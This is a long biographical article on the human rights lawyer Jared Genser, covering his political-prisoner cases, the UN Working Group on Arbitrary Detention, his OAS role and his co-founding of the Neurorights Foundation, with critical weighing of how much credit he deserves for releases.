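# Jared Genser: from defending political prisoners to advocating neurorights

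## Education, the first client and the founding of Freedom Now

Jared Genser is an American international human rights lawyer who became known for freeing political prisoners. He founded the nonprofit Freedom Now in 2001 and runs the law firm Perseus Strategies. He also co-founded the Neurorights Foundation and is its outside general counsel. As devices that record or alter brain activity improve, the foundation campaigns for legal protection of people's mental privacy, identity and agency.

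Genser earned a bachelor of science from Cornell University in 1995. By 1997 he was studying public policy at Harvard's Kennedy School, where he took a master's degree, and in 2001 he earned a law degree from the University of Michigan. He began his career as a management consultant at McKinsey & Company and later joined DLA Piper, a large international law firm. According to Perseus Strategies, he became a partner in the firm's government affairs practice, a field that deals more with legislators and officials than with courts.

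Genser first campaigned at Harvard, when China's president, Jiang Zemin, came to speak there in November 1997. He told The Christian Science Monitor, for its article *Freedom is his business*, that he did not object to the invitation but was angry about the red-carpet welcome and the likelihood that Jiang would meet no dissent. He and four Chinese dissidents, including Yang Jianli, who later became his client, organised a protest outside the lecture hall. It drew 5,000 students and was the largest protest at Harvard since the Vietnam War. The protesters were loud enough that the moderator asked Jiang about the noise.

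### James Mawdsley

Genser took on his first client, James Mawdsley, before he had a law degree. Mawdsley, a British-Australian in his twenties, had publicised what he saw the Myanmar army do, which according to the Monitor included burning down a school in a refugee camp. The authorities arrested him several times. On 1 September 1999, a court convicted him of illegal entry and sedition and sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

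Genser, then a second-year student, learned of the case while on a placement at a London law firm. In March 2000 he asked his boss if he could contact the family. Genser told them that he was only a student but had some ideas for getting Mawdsley home, and they accepted his offer to help.

He filed a complaint with the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention in Geneva, a panel of five independent experts that decides whether a person's detention breaks international law. That summer he moved to an internship at a law firm in Washington and got the firm to take the case for free. He knew nobody in Congress, so he also called the offices of members on key committees, explained who Mawdsley was and offered to send the facts. When aides asked whether he was the family's lawyer, or which firm he came from, he said he was a law student working on his own.

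Mawdsley was not American, but 23 members of Congress from both parties signed a letter pressing Myanmar to free him, and the State Department forwarded it to the Myanmar consulate. In October 2000, Genser was back in Michigan when he got a call saying that Mawdsley would be released. He flew to London and was waiting at Heathrow when Mawdsley arrived after 415 days in solitary confinement. Genser recalls that Mawdsley shook his hand and thanked him for saving his life.

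It is hard to establish how far Genser caused the release. The story comes largely from his own retelling, and the order of events (complaint, letter, release) is consistent with his explanation but does not prove it. Genser told The Christian Science Monitor that he now knew he could get a white man out of a Burmese prison, but not whether he could do the same for a Chinese man in China or a Sudanese man in Sudan.

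### How the Working Group handles a complaint

Complaints to the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention in Geneva became a regular part of Genser's method, and he later wrote a treatise on the group. The UN Commission on Human Rights set it up in 1991. Louis Joinet, a French lawyer who had reported on administrative detention to one of the commission's sub-bodies, had suggested either a single rapporteur or a group of five. According to Genser's treatise, *The UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention* (2019), Joinet leaned towards the group because it could deal with more varied kinds of detention. The experts now report to the Human Rights Council, the 47-state body that replaced the commission in 2006, and meet three times a year for five to eight working days.

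Northeastern University School of Law's online guide, *Working Group on Arbitrary Detention*, describes the panel as the only UN human rights mechanism whose power to decide individual complaints does not come from a treaty. A prisoner can therefore bring a complaint against any state, including those that have not joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant), a UN treaty that binds its members to respect rights such as liberty and privacy. The panel's experts judge those states by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which lawyers do not generally regard as binding.

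The prisoner, a relative, a representative or a human rights organisation can file a complaint with the Working Group, and so can governments and intergovernmental bodies. The International Bar Association's *Challenging arbitrary detention at the UN* (2026), a guide for practitioners, advises them to get explicit consent from the prisoner or the family first and to keep the file to 20 pages. They do not have to exhaust the national courts before filing. Prisoners in Europe have to choose between the Working Group and the European Court of Human Rights, because the court turns away any case that largely repeats a complaint the Working Group has already received.

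The Working Group sends the allegations to the government through diplomatic channels without naming whoever made them. The government has 60 days to answer and can get one extension of up to a month. The complainant then sees the answer and comments on it. If the government stays silent the experts decide anyway, and Genser, in *The UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention*, explains that they ordinarily take the complainant's allegations as fact. They look for any of five kinds of arbitrary detention:

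- Category I: the detention has no legal basis, as when a prison keeps someone after the sentence has ended.
- Category II: the state is holding the person for exercising a protected right, such as free expression, assembly or religion.
- Category III: the breaches of fair-trial rules are grave enough to make the detention arbitrary.
- Category IV: the state keeps asylum seekers, immigrants or refugees in prolonged administrative custody with no possibility of review.
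- Category V: the detention rests on discrimination, for instance by ethnic origin, religion, sex, disability or political opinion.

The experts issue a written Opinion on whether the detention is arbitrary, or they may keep the case open until they have more information. If they find it arbitrary, they also recommend a remedy. In September 2026, in the case of Selçuk Kozağaçlı, a human rights lawyer imprisoned in Türkiye, they called for immediate release, compensation and an independent investigation. Both sides then have six months to report on what has happened, and the Working Group can inform the Human Rights Council if the state has done nothing. Genser says it usually takes six months to a year to get from complaint to Opinion, and Kozağaçlı's case took seven months.

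That is too slow for a prisoner whose life is in danger. In such cases the Working Group can send an urgent appeal, a letter asking the government to make sure the prisoner's rights are respected. In the letter, the experts make clear that they have not yet judged whether the detention is arbitrary.

In 2024 the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention issued 71 Opinions covering 149 people in 41 countries, and sent urgent appeals on behalf of another 556 people (Bochnakian, *Silence Prolongs Suffering*, 2025). The number of Opinions was down from 88 in 2022, by the Working Group's own count, and 77 in 2023 (UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention, 2024). Ganna Yudkivska, who chaired the Working Group, told the UN Human Rights Council in September 2025 that nearly six in ten states do not respond to its communications.

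No one can force a state to comply with an Opinion. ALQST (2025), a group that monitors human rights in Saudi Arabia, told the council that the Working Group had issued 33 Opinions on that country and that only five people had been freed. Freedom Now's *Statement to the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention* (2026) reports that the Rwandan opposition politician Victoire Ingabire remained in prison after an Opinion in her favour in 2026. Freedom Now also complained of retaliation against prisoners and their relatives after a filing, though it reported that four of its clients had won full or conditional release during the year under review. For 2024, Bochnakian records that Poland's delegate welcomed 45 releases, equal to about three in ten of the 149 people in that year's Opinions. That proportion is not a reliable success rate, because some of the 45 may have had their Opinions in earlier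 years and governments may have had other reasons for freeing them.

Genser accepts that the Working Group cannot enforce its Opinions, but he argues that people with some power over the detaining government can use them. Once five independent UN experts have found that a detention breaks international law, a senator or newspaper editor no longer has to rely on the word of the prisoner's lawyer. Anwar Ibrahim, a Malaysian politician who was Genser's client, makes this case in measured terms in an endorsement for the book that Genser has put online. The Working Group called for Anwar's release in 2015. He was freed only after several more years of work and the Malaysian election of May 2018, but he considers the Opinion an important milestone because it damaged the prime minister's attempts to justify holding him. On this argument, an Opinion's value depends heavily on how people use it afterwards,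 and a prisoner with no campaign behind him will get much less out of one.

Genser has put a lot of work into making the procedure usable by others. In 2008 he and Margaret Winterkorn-Meikle published an article on the theory and practice of the Working Group in the *Columbia Human Rights Law Review*. In 2011 Freedom Now joined the UN and the information company Thomson Reuters to build a searchable database of the Opinions. The treatise, published in 2019, covers a body of more than 1,200 Opinions, includes studies of five cases in which Genser was lead counsel, and is free to download.

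### Freedom Now and Ayub Masih

Genser founded Freedom Now in May 2001, at first with only volunteers, after the Mawdsley case gave him the idea. He also wanted an organisation to name when he rang officials who had never heard of him. Freedom Now aimed to free prisoners of conscience, people held for their political, religious or other beliefs or for who they are, by combining legal, political and press work on each case. The Charles Bronfman Prize's *Jared Genser*, a profile from the foundation that honoured him in 2010, adds that the prisoner must not have used or advocated violence.

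Freedom Now picks cases that represent wider abuses in a country, in the hope that a win will affect policy as well as free one prisoner. Genser has two further tests for taking a client. He must firmly believe that the person is innocent, and he wants the family to retain him or at least be in direct contact, so that they can make decisions quickly. This selection may affect the organisation's results, because a group that chooses its clients can also consider its chances of freeing them. The Bronfman profile credits Freedom Now with 77 releases. Freedom Now's *About Us* says the organisation has represented nearly 200 people since 2001. Andrea Prasow now runs it, and Genser is not among the staff and board members listed on that page.

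One of its first clients was Ayub Masih, a Pakistani Christian on death row. A Muslim neighbour had accused him of saying that Christianity was right and of recommending Salman Rushdie's *The Satanic Verses*. Pakistan's penal code prescribes death for defiling the name of the Prophet Muhammad. In its statement on the case, *Pakistan*, Amnesty International said it believed the real motive was a land dispute in the village. Police arrested Masih on 14 October 1996, and he spent his imprisonment in a small solitary cell in Multan where daytime temperatures often passed 49 degrees Celsius. During the trial, the same neighbour shot and wounded him in the courthouse but was not charged. Extremists in the courtroom threatened to kill Masih and his lawyers if he won. The court sentenced him to death in April 1998, and the Lahore High Court upheld the sentence in July 2001.

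Masih's family retained Genser that September. On 8 October he filed a complaint under the urgent procedure, arguing that the authorities had arrested Masih for belonging to a religious minority and that his trial had been unfair. The Opinion came less than eight weeks later, on 30 November. Genser attributes the speed to a prompt reply from Pakistan and a conveniently timed session. The Working Group agreed that the trial had been unfair, citing a biased witness, a hostile courtroom and the failure to show Masih the evidence against him, and called for a pardon or a retrial. It made no finding on religious freedom and treated the rule that only a Muslim judge may hear a blasphemy case as another defect in the trial. Genser believes the experts avoided a finding on religion because it could have looked like a verdict on the blasphemy law itself.

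For some months the case made no progress. Genser asked to see Pakistan's ambassador in Washington, but she declined, saying that the Supreme Court was considering the case. He then worked with another organisation, Jubilee Campaign, to get 12 US senators to write privately to President Pervez Musharraf asking for a pardon. Eleven signed a joint letter on 2 July 2002 and the twelfth wrote separately. Many of them sat on the subcommittee that handled foreign aid to Pakistan, and Genser writes that the campaigners chose them for that reason. The government brought the hearing forward. On 15 August 2002 (Genser's book gives the 16th), three Supreme Court judges acquitted Masih and ordered his release.

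The timing favours Genser's account. The Opinion had no visible effect in the seven months before the senators' letters, and Masih was acquitted six weeks after them. But Genser was far from alone. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn's report of the hearing, *SC acquits blasphemy accused* (2002), says the judges ruled after hearing Abid Hasan Minto, a senior Supreme Court lawyer. Human rights leaders around the world had been calling for Masih's release for six years, according to International Christian Concern's *Blasphemy Prisoner Acquitted After Six Years in Prison* (2002). Genser has called the result a collective victory but claimed the strategy as his own.

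He and Freedom Now also maintain that the judges' oral ruling echoed the Working Group's reasoning on due process.  

reported only a short order, with detailed reasons to follow, so that claim rests mainly on the word of Masih's advocates. Freedom Now regards the acquittal as a precedent for other people accused of blasphemy. Amnesty International welcomed it too, but said that the law itself had to be amended.

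Masih was still in danger in Pakistan after his acquittal. Genser and Jubilee Campaign worked with the State Department to arrange for him to leave the country, and Genser secured him emergency permission to enter the United States within 48 hours. Genser met Masih at the airport when he landed in Washington on 4 September 2002. The United States later granted Masih asylum.

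## Political prisoners' cases and the move to Perseus Strategies

Genser was working at DLA Piper, his first job after law school, when he learned that China had imprisoned Yang Jianli, one of the dissidents who had organised the 1997 Harvard protest with him. He approached Yang's wife and offered to represent her husband pro bono.

### Yang Jianli

Yang had left China after the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, and later earned doctorates at Berkeley and Harvard. China would not give him a passport, so in April 2002 he returned using a friend's papers to look into labour unrest. Police arrested him at Kunming airport on 26 April. He had been in solitary confinement for 15 months when a Chinese lawyer told him that Genser was representing him abroad. His first reaction was "That young man?", he told The Christian Science Monitor.

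The Working Group adopted Opinion 2/2003 on 7 May 2003. *Opinions adopted by the Working Group on Arbitrary Detention* (2003) records a narrow finding that China had held Yang for more than two months without an arrest warrant and without letting his family hire a lawyer, and that this was serious enough to make the detention arbitrary. The experts did not decide whether China was punishing him for his politics. They asked the government to "remedy the situation" but did not expressly ask it to release him. VOA's *UN Says China is Arbitrarily Detaining Suspect* (2003) nonetheless referred to UN calls for his release, and added that activists hoped the ruling would increase political pressure on China.

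Genser supplied much of that pressure. He got Harvard faculty and senators from both parties to sign petitions, and he pressed the State Department. Campaigners also took a birthday card for Yang to the Chinese embassy in Washington.

The Opinion became public on 4 June 2003, and the next day a foreign ministry spokeswoman insisted that the detention was lawful, as VOA reported in *China Defends Detention of Democracy Activist* (2003). On 17 July, according to Amnesty International's *China* (2003), the authorities charged Yang with spying as well as illegal entry. A court sentenced him to five years. The Monitor credits Genser with leading the effort that freed Yang, but Yang served the whole term and left prison in April 2007, five years after his arrest.

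China's offers to Yang along the way are better evidence that the campaign had an effect. Dui Hua's *Welcome Return for Chinese Dissident Others Not Free to Travel* (2007), a statement by a San Francisco foundation that follows Chinese prisoners' cases, records that he refused four chances of early release, one of them at the airport, partly because the authorities would not guarantee his right to come back. In August 2007 he got a Chinese passport and rejoined his family in Boston. He was still under a one-year loss of political rights, so issuing the passport seems to have broken Chinese law, and other exiles from 1989 could not get one. Dui Hua saw a possible motive in the Beijing Olympics, then a year away. The Olympics and the campaign could both have played a part, since a government preparing to host the Games had more reason to care what senators thought.

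### Aung San Suu Kyi

Aung San Suu Kyi's family hired Genser in 2006. She led Myanmar's democracy movement, had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1991, and had already spent years under house arrest. Her latest detention had begun on 30 May 2003, when the army took her into "protective custody" after she survived an attack. The generals never charged her. They relied on a 1975 law that let them restrict anyone they thought might endanger the state, and they renewed the order every year.

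The Working Group issued six Opinions in Aung San Suu Kyi's favour between 1992 and 2010, three of them after Genser became her lawyer. The most interesting is Opinion 46/2008, *Ms. Aung San Suu Kyi v. Myanmar* (2010), in which the experts found that the army had broken its own law. The 1975 act allowed at most five years of restriction, and in May 2008 the government had ordered a sixth. The experts noted that the further year would exceed the limit even if the five years had begun only when officials signed the first order in November 2003. They called for her immediate and unconditional release. Myanmar had not answered the complaint.

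Dozens of organisations were campaigning for Suu Kyi, but they had little reason to work together. Genser proposed a joint letter to the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, from as many former presidents and prime ministers as they could find. Every group would help recruit signatories, and when the letter went out, each could issue its own press release and share the credit. They sent the letter in December 2008 with 112 signatures.

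Such campaigns have led Genser to think that governments stop noticing constant low-level publicity, so he plans a burst of attention, lets it die down, and then tries for a bigger one. An Opinion suits this approach because it is newsworthy and the lawyer can partly control its announcement. In June 2010 his organisation, Freedom Now, publicised another Opinion, 12/2010, in *UN Declares Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Aung San Suu Kyi’s Detention Illegal* (2010).

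It is much harder to show that any of this freed her. When Ban went to Myanmar in July 2009, the generals refused to let him see her. They were already trying her for breaking the terms of her house arrest, because an American had swum uninvited across a lake to her home. The trial ended in another 18 months of house arrest, which kept her out of the 7 November 2010 election. The army released her six days after the vote, when the term ran out. Outside pressure may have helped to keep the sentence short, but the generals chose a date that suited them. The army arrested her again when it seized power in February 2021.

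### Liu Xiaobo

Liu Xiaobo was a literary scholar who helped to draft Charter 08, a call for political reform in China. Police took him from his home on 8 December 2008. A year later a Beijing court tried him for "inciting subversion of state power", based on the charter and six articles. The court gave the defence 14 minutes of the two-hour trial and sentenced Liu to 11 years in prison. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2010. Genser got to know Liu's wife, Liu Xia, that year and took the case.

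The Working Group went further than it had for Yang. Its *No. 15/2011 (China)* (2012), adopted on 5 May 2011, found both an unfair trial and a punishment for free expression. China had argued that its restrictions on speech were within the limits allowed by international law. The Working Group answered that China had not justified the interference or shown it to be proportionate, and called for his immediate release and compensation. A companion Opinion covered Liu Xia, whom the authorities were holding at home.

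Genser kept up the campaign for seven years. He published articles in American newspapers, one of them with Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop and Liu's fellow laureate. In 2015 Freedom Now made a submission to the UN Committee Against Torture. China did not release Liu, who died of cancer in custody on 13 July 2017. Genser says the authorities denied Liu treatment until it was too late, and he calls the day Liu died the worst of his career.

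Yang and Liu had the same lawyer and faced the same government, and Liu had the stronger Opinion and far more fame. But Yang had lived abroad for years, and China could get rid of him by putting him on a plane. Liu had organised hundreds of signatories inside the country. A campaign can make holding a prisoner more damaging for a government, but China's leaders seem to have thought that freeing Liu would do them far more harm.

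After Liu Xiaobo's death, Genser turned to Liu Xia's case. On 31 July 2017, Freedom Now filed a complaint with another UN panel, on enforced disappearances. Perseus Strategies' *Liu Xiaobo & Liu Xia* records that China let her leave on 10 July 2018, after seven and a half years of detention. She flew to Berlin the day after China's premier met Angela Merkel there, and German diplomats had long pressed for her release, so they deserve at least as much credit for it as Genser.

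### Siamak Namazi

Siamak Namazi, an Iranian-American businessman based in Dubai, had argued for better relations between his two countries. Iran arrested him on 13 October 2015. It left him out of a prisoner exchange with the United States in January 2016, although Genser says it had promised to release him afterwards. In February his father Baquer, a retired UNICEF official, flew to Iran to seek his son's release, and the authorities arrested him too. Each man received a ten-year prison sentence for "collusion with an enemy state", meaning the United States.

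In Opinion 49/2017 the Working Group found that Iran had denied both men lawyers, proper access to the evidence and any real chance to speak at their own trials. It also found that Iran had discriminated against them as dual nationals, and noted an "emerging pattern" of such cases. Genser announced the finding in a Perseus Strategies press release, *United Nations Decides the Detentions of U.S. Citizens Siamak and Baquer Namazi* (2017), on 18 September 2017, the day Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, arrived in New York for the UN General Assembly. The UN had not yet officially published the Opinion, and the news report *UN Group Says Two Americans Unjustly Held In Iran* described the timing as an attempt to pressure Rouhani.

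In October 2022, Iran lifted Baquer's travel ban and briefly let Siamak out of prison. Siamak left Iran in September 2023 with four other Americans. In return, the United States granted clemency to five Iranians and let about $6 billion of Iran's frozen oil money move from South Korea to Qatar for humanitarian spending.

Genser was close to the negotiations but did not control them, and evidently followed them from outside. A few weeks before the release, he heard at a Washington reception that the talks were "dead in the water", but at eight that evening a source texted him that a deal might be possible. He could still make it harder for American officials to leave Namazi behind a second time. Roger Carstens, the US envoy for hostage affairs, told The Christian Science Monitor that he once suggested Genser put a plan on paper and woke the next morning to a finished document.

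The deal was also the kind Genser had criticised. A year earlier he told the Monitor that such trades reward hostage-taking, and he traced the practice to the release of Iranian assets that ended the Tehran embassy crisis in 1981. He wanted governments to adopt a pact modelled on NATO's Article 5, under which a hostage taken from one member would count as taken from all. The members would jointly condemn the state, sanction the people responsible and block development and security aid.

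The pact is in some tension with such deals, but Genser never claimed that it would end them. He said it would increase the penalty for taking hostages and "make deals happen more quickly". A lawyer whose client has been in Evin prison for eight years can hardly refuse an exchange on principle. The plan's weakness is its reliance on other countries' sanctions. Iran was already under heavy American sanctions when it arrested both Namazis, so much depends on whether additional sanctions would hurt it more, and on whether other countries would accept the consequences of imposing them for someone else's citizen.

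### Choosing clients and paying for the work

Namazi's case met Genser's test that a client should represent wider abuses, since the experts saw a pattern in it. But Genser admits that geography, money and the details of a case also matter, and that he has become more selective over time. Before he plans anything, he wants to know why the government arrested this person at this moment, so he can work out what it might want.

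For his first decade, Genser defended political prisoners alongside other jobs. He worked overtime at consulting and law firms so that they would let him bring in clients who paid nothing. DLA Piper also put its name to long reports on countries, including one on Myanmar in 2005 and one on North Korea in 2006, both calling on the UN Security Council to act.

In 2011 Genser left his partnership and founded Perseus Strategies, which The Charles Bronfman Prize describes as a law and consulting firm for human rights, humanitarian causes and corporate social responsibility. He says people cannot make a living representing political prisoners, so paying clients have to support the rest of the work. The paid work has ranged from international child abduction to neurotechnology, devices that record or alter nervous system activity. In October 2022 the Monitor reported that more than half of his clients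 were pro bono. A year later the published figure was 30 to 40 per cent of the firm's cases. Both could be right, since one counts clients and the other counts cases.

The Monitor also reported that Genser represented a foreign government with human rights problems but would not name it. Without the name, outsiders cannot judge whether that work conflicts with the rest of his practice.

The Maldives deported Genser on arrival in 2016, when he was trying to free the former president Mohamed Nasheed. Venezuela and Cambodia have banned him. In June 2023 he learned that someone had put Pegasus, an Israeli-made spyware program, on his phone.

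### The Organization of American States

In October 2020 Luis Almagro, secretary general of the Organization of American States, appointed Genser as Special Adviser on the Responsibility to Protect. Genser held the post until 2025. UN members endorsed the responsibility to protect as a principle in 2005. Under it, every state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and other states should act if it manifestly fails to do so.

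His first report, *Fostering Impunity*, came out on 2 December 2020 and dealt with Venezuela. Fatou Bensouda, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had begun a preliminary examination of the country in February 2018 but had not opened a full investigation, and Genser argued that this failure was encouraging further crimes. Less than two weeks later, her office said it had a reasonable basis to believe that Venezuelan authorities had committed crimes against humanity. Her successor, Karim Khan, opened an investigation in November 2021.

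The report is very unlikely to have led to the finding, which came soon afterwards and rested on almost three years of work. It may have added to the pressure for the later decision, though six states had already formally asked the court to investigate in 2018. Genser was also not a neutral assessor, because he had been a lawyer for Leopoldo López, one of Venezuela's best-known opposition politicians. In September 2022 he followed with a broader report on how the organisation could prevent and respond to atrocities.

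### How many people has he freed?

Published totals of the prisoners Genser has helped to free differ. Freedom Now counts 77 releases, while The Charles Bronfman Prize credits Genser personally with helping to free 40 prisoners through his work inside and outside the organisation. The prize's undated profile describes Suu Kyi as Myanmar's leader, so it was probably written between 2016 and early 2021. In October 2022 the Monitor put Genser's own total at more than 350, and elsewhere in the same article at 350 over the past decade. A year later the figure was 341, from 20 countries over some 20 years. Because a running total cannot fall, at least one of these figures is imprecise or based on a different definition.

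The jump from 40 to about 350 probably comes from group cases. Genser's treatise includes a chapter on Turkey's Sledgehammer trials, in which courts convicted hundreds of military officers of plotting a coup. The Working Group found the detention of 250 defendants arbitrary in 2013, and more than 200 were released in 2014 after Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled that the trials had violated their rights. If Genser counts all of them, the case makes up most of the total. None of the figures comes with a list of names, so this is a guess.

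"Helped to free" is also a loose phrase. The Bronfman profile includes Yang, who served his full sentence, and Suu Kyi, whose term had expired. The totals are best read as counts of people released after Genser had worked on their cases.

Perseus Strategies also says that he has been pro bono counsel to five Nobel Peace Prize laureates. The figure counts clients rather than releases, and only three of the five were prisoners: Suu Kyi, Liu and the Belarusian activist Ales Bialiatski. The other two, Tutu and the writer and Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel, were free when Genser advised them. Wiesel commissioned the 2006 report on North Korea with Václav Havel, the former Czech president, and Kjell Magne Bondevik, a former prime minister of Norway.

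### Ales Bialiatski and Yim Leak

Bialiatski founded Viasna, a group that documents political imprisonment in Belarus. The authorities arrested him in 2021, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2022 while in custody. In March 2023 a court sentenced him to ten years for smuggling cash and financing protests. Genser has represented him since 2023. His release, like Namazi's, depended on an offer that only a government could make. Belarus freed him and 122 other prisoners on 13 December 2025, after talks in which the United States agreed to lift sanctions on Belarusian potash, a major export.

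Genser's newest known client, the Cambodian businessman Yim Leak, is very different. Thailand suspects him of laundering money for the gangs that run online scams from South-East Asia. On 18 September 2026, the New York law firm Seiden Law announced in *International Human Rights Lawyer Jared Genser and Former White House Counsel* (2026) that Genser and Lanny Davis, who once worked for Bill Clinton, had joined Yim Leak's "legal and advocacy team".

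On 27 October a Thai court issued arrest warrants for Yim Leak and six others. Police charged the group with conspiracy to launder money and said they would seize assets worth more than $1 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Thailand vows to seize over $1.28 billion from accused scam money launderers* (2026). They believed Yim Leak had already left Thailand. Earlier, in July, the Thai news site Bangkokbiznews (2026) reported that, according to an opposition lawmaker, police had told a parliamentary committee they had found no evidence tying him to Huione, a Cambodian financial group that the United States accuses of laundering scam money.

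Yim Leak's lawyers accuse Thai officials of trying him in the media and say that Thailand froze more than $600 million, including his family's money, without a hearing. Seiden Law's *Prosecuted by Press Conference* (2026) announced that the family had sent an urgent appeal to UN human rights experts in October, citing the presumption of innocence and the protection of a child. In November, the firm reported that a US federal judge had let Yim Leak seek evidence for the Thai proceedings from Jacob Sims, an American researcher on the scam industry.

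Combining an appeal to UN experts with a press campaign is typical of Genser, though the Straits Times report does not mention him and his part is unclear. Yim Leak is a wealthy man contesting an asset freeze, which makes him very different from the prisoners of conscience whose cases made Genser's name. He has not been convicted of anything, however, and people accused of financial crimes also have a right to due process. He comes from an elite political family, and his brother is a senior police official in Cambodia. In June 2022 Genser stood on the steps of a Phnom Penh court to defend Theary Seng, a Cambodian-American lawyer whom the Cambodian government was prosecuting for treason, and Cambodia barred him for it.

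## Meeting Rafael Yuste and founding the Neurorights Foundation

Genser knew very little about neurotechnology until late 2020, when an hour-long call with Rafael Yuste led him to take up a second cause alongside defending political prisoners. Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, had led the scientists who proposed the BRAIN Initiative, a large research programme that the Obama administration launched in 2013. He had since come to fear what such research could lead to.

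### The mouse experiment and the five neurorights

Yuste's fear dates from an experiment he described to the news site Coda Story. His team fitted transparent chambers into the skulls of mice so that lasers could reach the visual cortex, which processes sight. They trained the mice to lick a juice spout whenever a screen showed a pattern of black and white bars, and used one laser to map the neurons that responded. They then activated those neurons with a second laser, at a different wavelength, without showing the bars, and the mice licked exactly as if they had seen them.

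Yuste was ecstatic in the lab, but that night he could not sleep, because he had realised that people would one day be able to do this to each other. The experiment was far from that, since it needed surgery and replayed one image that the mice had already learned to respond to. In 2021 Yuste thought that precise control of human brains was at least a decade or two away, and that decoding them was the more urgent problem.

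In 2017 he brought 25 experts to Columbia's Morningside campus for a three-day workshop. They included neuroscientists, doctors, ethicists and engineers, some of them from Google and the neurotechnology company Kernel. The Morningside Group, as they became known, published their concerns in the journal *Nature* that November. The Neurorights Foundation now lists them as five neurorights:

- Mental privacy: people can keep data about their mental activity from unwanted disclosure.
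- Personal identity: people control their own mental integrity and sense of self.
- Free will, also called agency: people choose their own actions, without outside manipulation.
- Fair access to mental augmentation: society shares out justly the benefits of devices that improve memory, perception or other abilities.
- Protection from bias: technology does not insert or amplify prejudice, as a hiring algorithm might if it misread an applicant's brain data.

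Two other scholars, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, independently made a similar proposal in the same year.

### The Tällberg introduction

The Tällberg Foundation, a Swedish organisation, gives an annual $50,000 prize for global leadership. Yuste won it in 2018. Genser won it in 2020 for using the law to free political prisoners and challenge autocracy, according to the foundation's *Announcing the 2020 Winners of the Tällberg Eliasson Global Leadership Prize* (2020).

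Yuste said on the podcast of EFF, an American digital rights group, that someone on the award committee decided he and Genser should talk and acted as "a matchmaker". Until then, Yuste had avoided law and human rights because he thought he had better things to do. On the same podcast, Genser called their conversation "probably the most impactful one hour call" of the past decade of his career. When Yuste told him about the mice, he thought of *The Matrix*. Genser had read a little about neurotechnology before the call but had no idea how fast it was developing or how sensitive the data was.

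Genser and Yuste probably spoke in the autumn of 2020, since Genser's prize became public on 25 November and their first joint paper came out that winter. Genser says they founded the Neurorights Foundation "very shortly thereafter", which seems to mean within about a year. Yuste already had an advocacy group at Columbia, the NeuroRights Initiative, which dated from 2019 and later became part of the foundation. The podcaster Kent Bye reported that the initiative sponsored a conference under its own name in May 2021. That August, the Tällberg Foundation's *Understanding—and Protecting—Neurorights* (2021) still credited the list of rights to the initiative.

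Judging by tax records, the Neurorights Foundation was most likely founded in 2021. Cause IQ's *Neurorights Foundation*, a profile compiled from US filings, includes a notice for the 2021 tax year, so the foundation must have existed by the end of that year. Another copy of the tax data, *NEURORIGHTS FOUNDATION INC*, says it was established in March 2022, but that is the date of the ruling on its tax status.

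### Founders, money and an unpaid counsel

The foundation had a third founder, Jamie Daves, though interviewers usually present Genser and Yuste as the only two. Daves is the foundation's treasurer and runs Everyone, Inc., a firm that creates and invests in technology companies. He was previously a founder or executive at several media and technology companies and an adviser at the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator. Yuste chairs the board. The foundation operates out of his lab, according to Columbia Magazine, which names only him as founder.

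The Neurorights Foundation is a small organisation. In 2022 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American funder of science, awarded it $250,000 to review consumer devices with the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and to develop privacy and human rights frameworks for neurotechnology. The Sloan Foundation's *Neurorights Foundation, Inc* names Yuste as the investigator. In 2023 the Neurorights Foundation spent $101,898 and had a total income of $125,000, which is half the Sloan award and may have been an instalment of it.

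Genser is the foundation's outside general counsel, meaning that he is its chief legal adviser but works from his own firm, Perseus Strategies. An organisation often hires an outside lawyer partly to get advice from someone with no stake in its plans, which Genser cannot offer because he helped to found the foundation and sits on its board. He does bring a working law firm. Stephanie Herrmann, his co-author on the first two papers, was a legal extern at Perseus when she worked on the first and the foundation's staff attorney by the second.

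Yuste told EFF that he and Genser do the work pro bono, and the foundation's 2023 filing lists Genser's pay as $0. That figure covers his pay as an officer and would not necessarily include fees to his firm, but the foundation spends only about $100,000 a year, so any such fees could not have been very large.

### The first joint papers

The first paper, *It's Time for Neuro-Rights* by Yuste, Genser and Herrmann, appeared in the Winter 2021 issue of *Horizons*, an international affairs journal. They argued that neurotechnology, unlike any earlier technology, can expose what people are thinking and change what they choose to do. The drafters of the human rights treaties had foreseen neither problem, and the three wrote of "the need for new human rights to be created". They wanted the UN to set up an expert commission to define neurorights, and later to adopt a new treaty or add protocols to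 the old ones.

The second paper was much more thorough. In *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology*, Genser, Herrmann and Yuste (2022) went through seven UN treaties article by article to assess which articles already protect people from the misuse of neurotechnology, which could with further interpretation, and which fall short. Columbia News' *New Report Promotes Innovation and Protects Human Rights in Neurotechnology* (2022) states that the UN secretary-general commissioned the report. The report itself says the foundation proposed the study after talking to senior UN officials.

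The paper found agency the best protected of the five neurorights, followed by freedom from algorithmic bias, because ideas of free will and non-discrimination appear throughout the treaties. Identity was the least protected. Article 18 of the Covenant, for instance, protects freedom of "conscience", but neither the treaty nor the official commentary defines the word.

The authors found only two articles in the Covenant that already give broad protection, and only when read together: Article 1(1), on self-determination, and Article 2, on non-discrimination. This is one of the weaker parts of the report because it treats self-determination as an individual's right to a sense of self and free will. The Covenant grants self-determination to "all peoples", and lawyers generally understand it as a right of groups, so a prisoner forced to wear a brain-reading helmet would be unwise to rely on it.

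The paper is more convincing on the articles that need interpretation. Article 7 forbids medical or scientific experiments without consent, but a police force that scanned a suspect's brain could say it was not conducting an experiment. Article 9 protects liberty, which the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, has interpreted as freedom from physical confinement. A device that controlled someone's decisions might therefore not violate Article 9.

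The paper's best example comes from the Convention Against Torture, which defines torture by severe pain or suffering. If officials forced an implant on a detainee to get a confession, they would clearly be torturing him. If they used a painless headset that did not injure him, their conduct might not meet the definition, or even the lower standard for cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The paper warns that police could then have a reason to prefer the headset.

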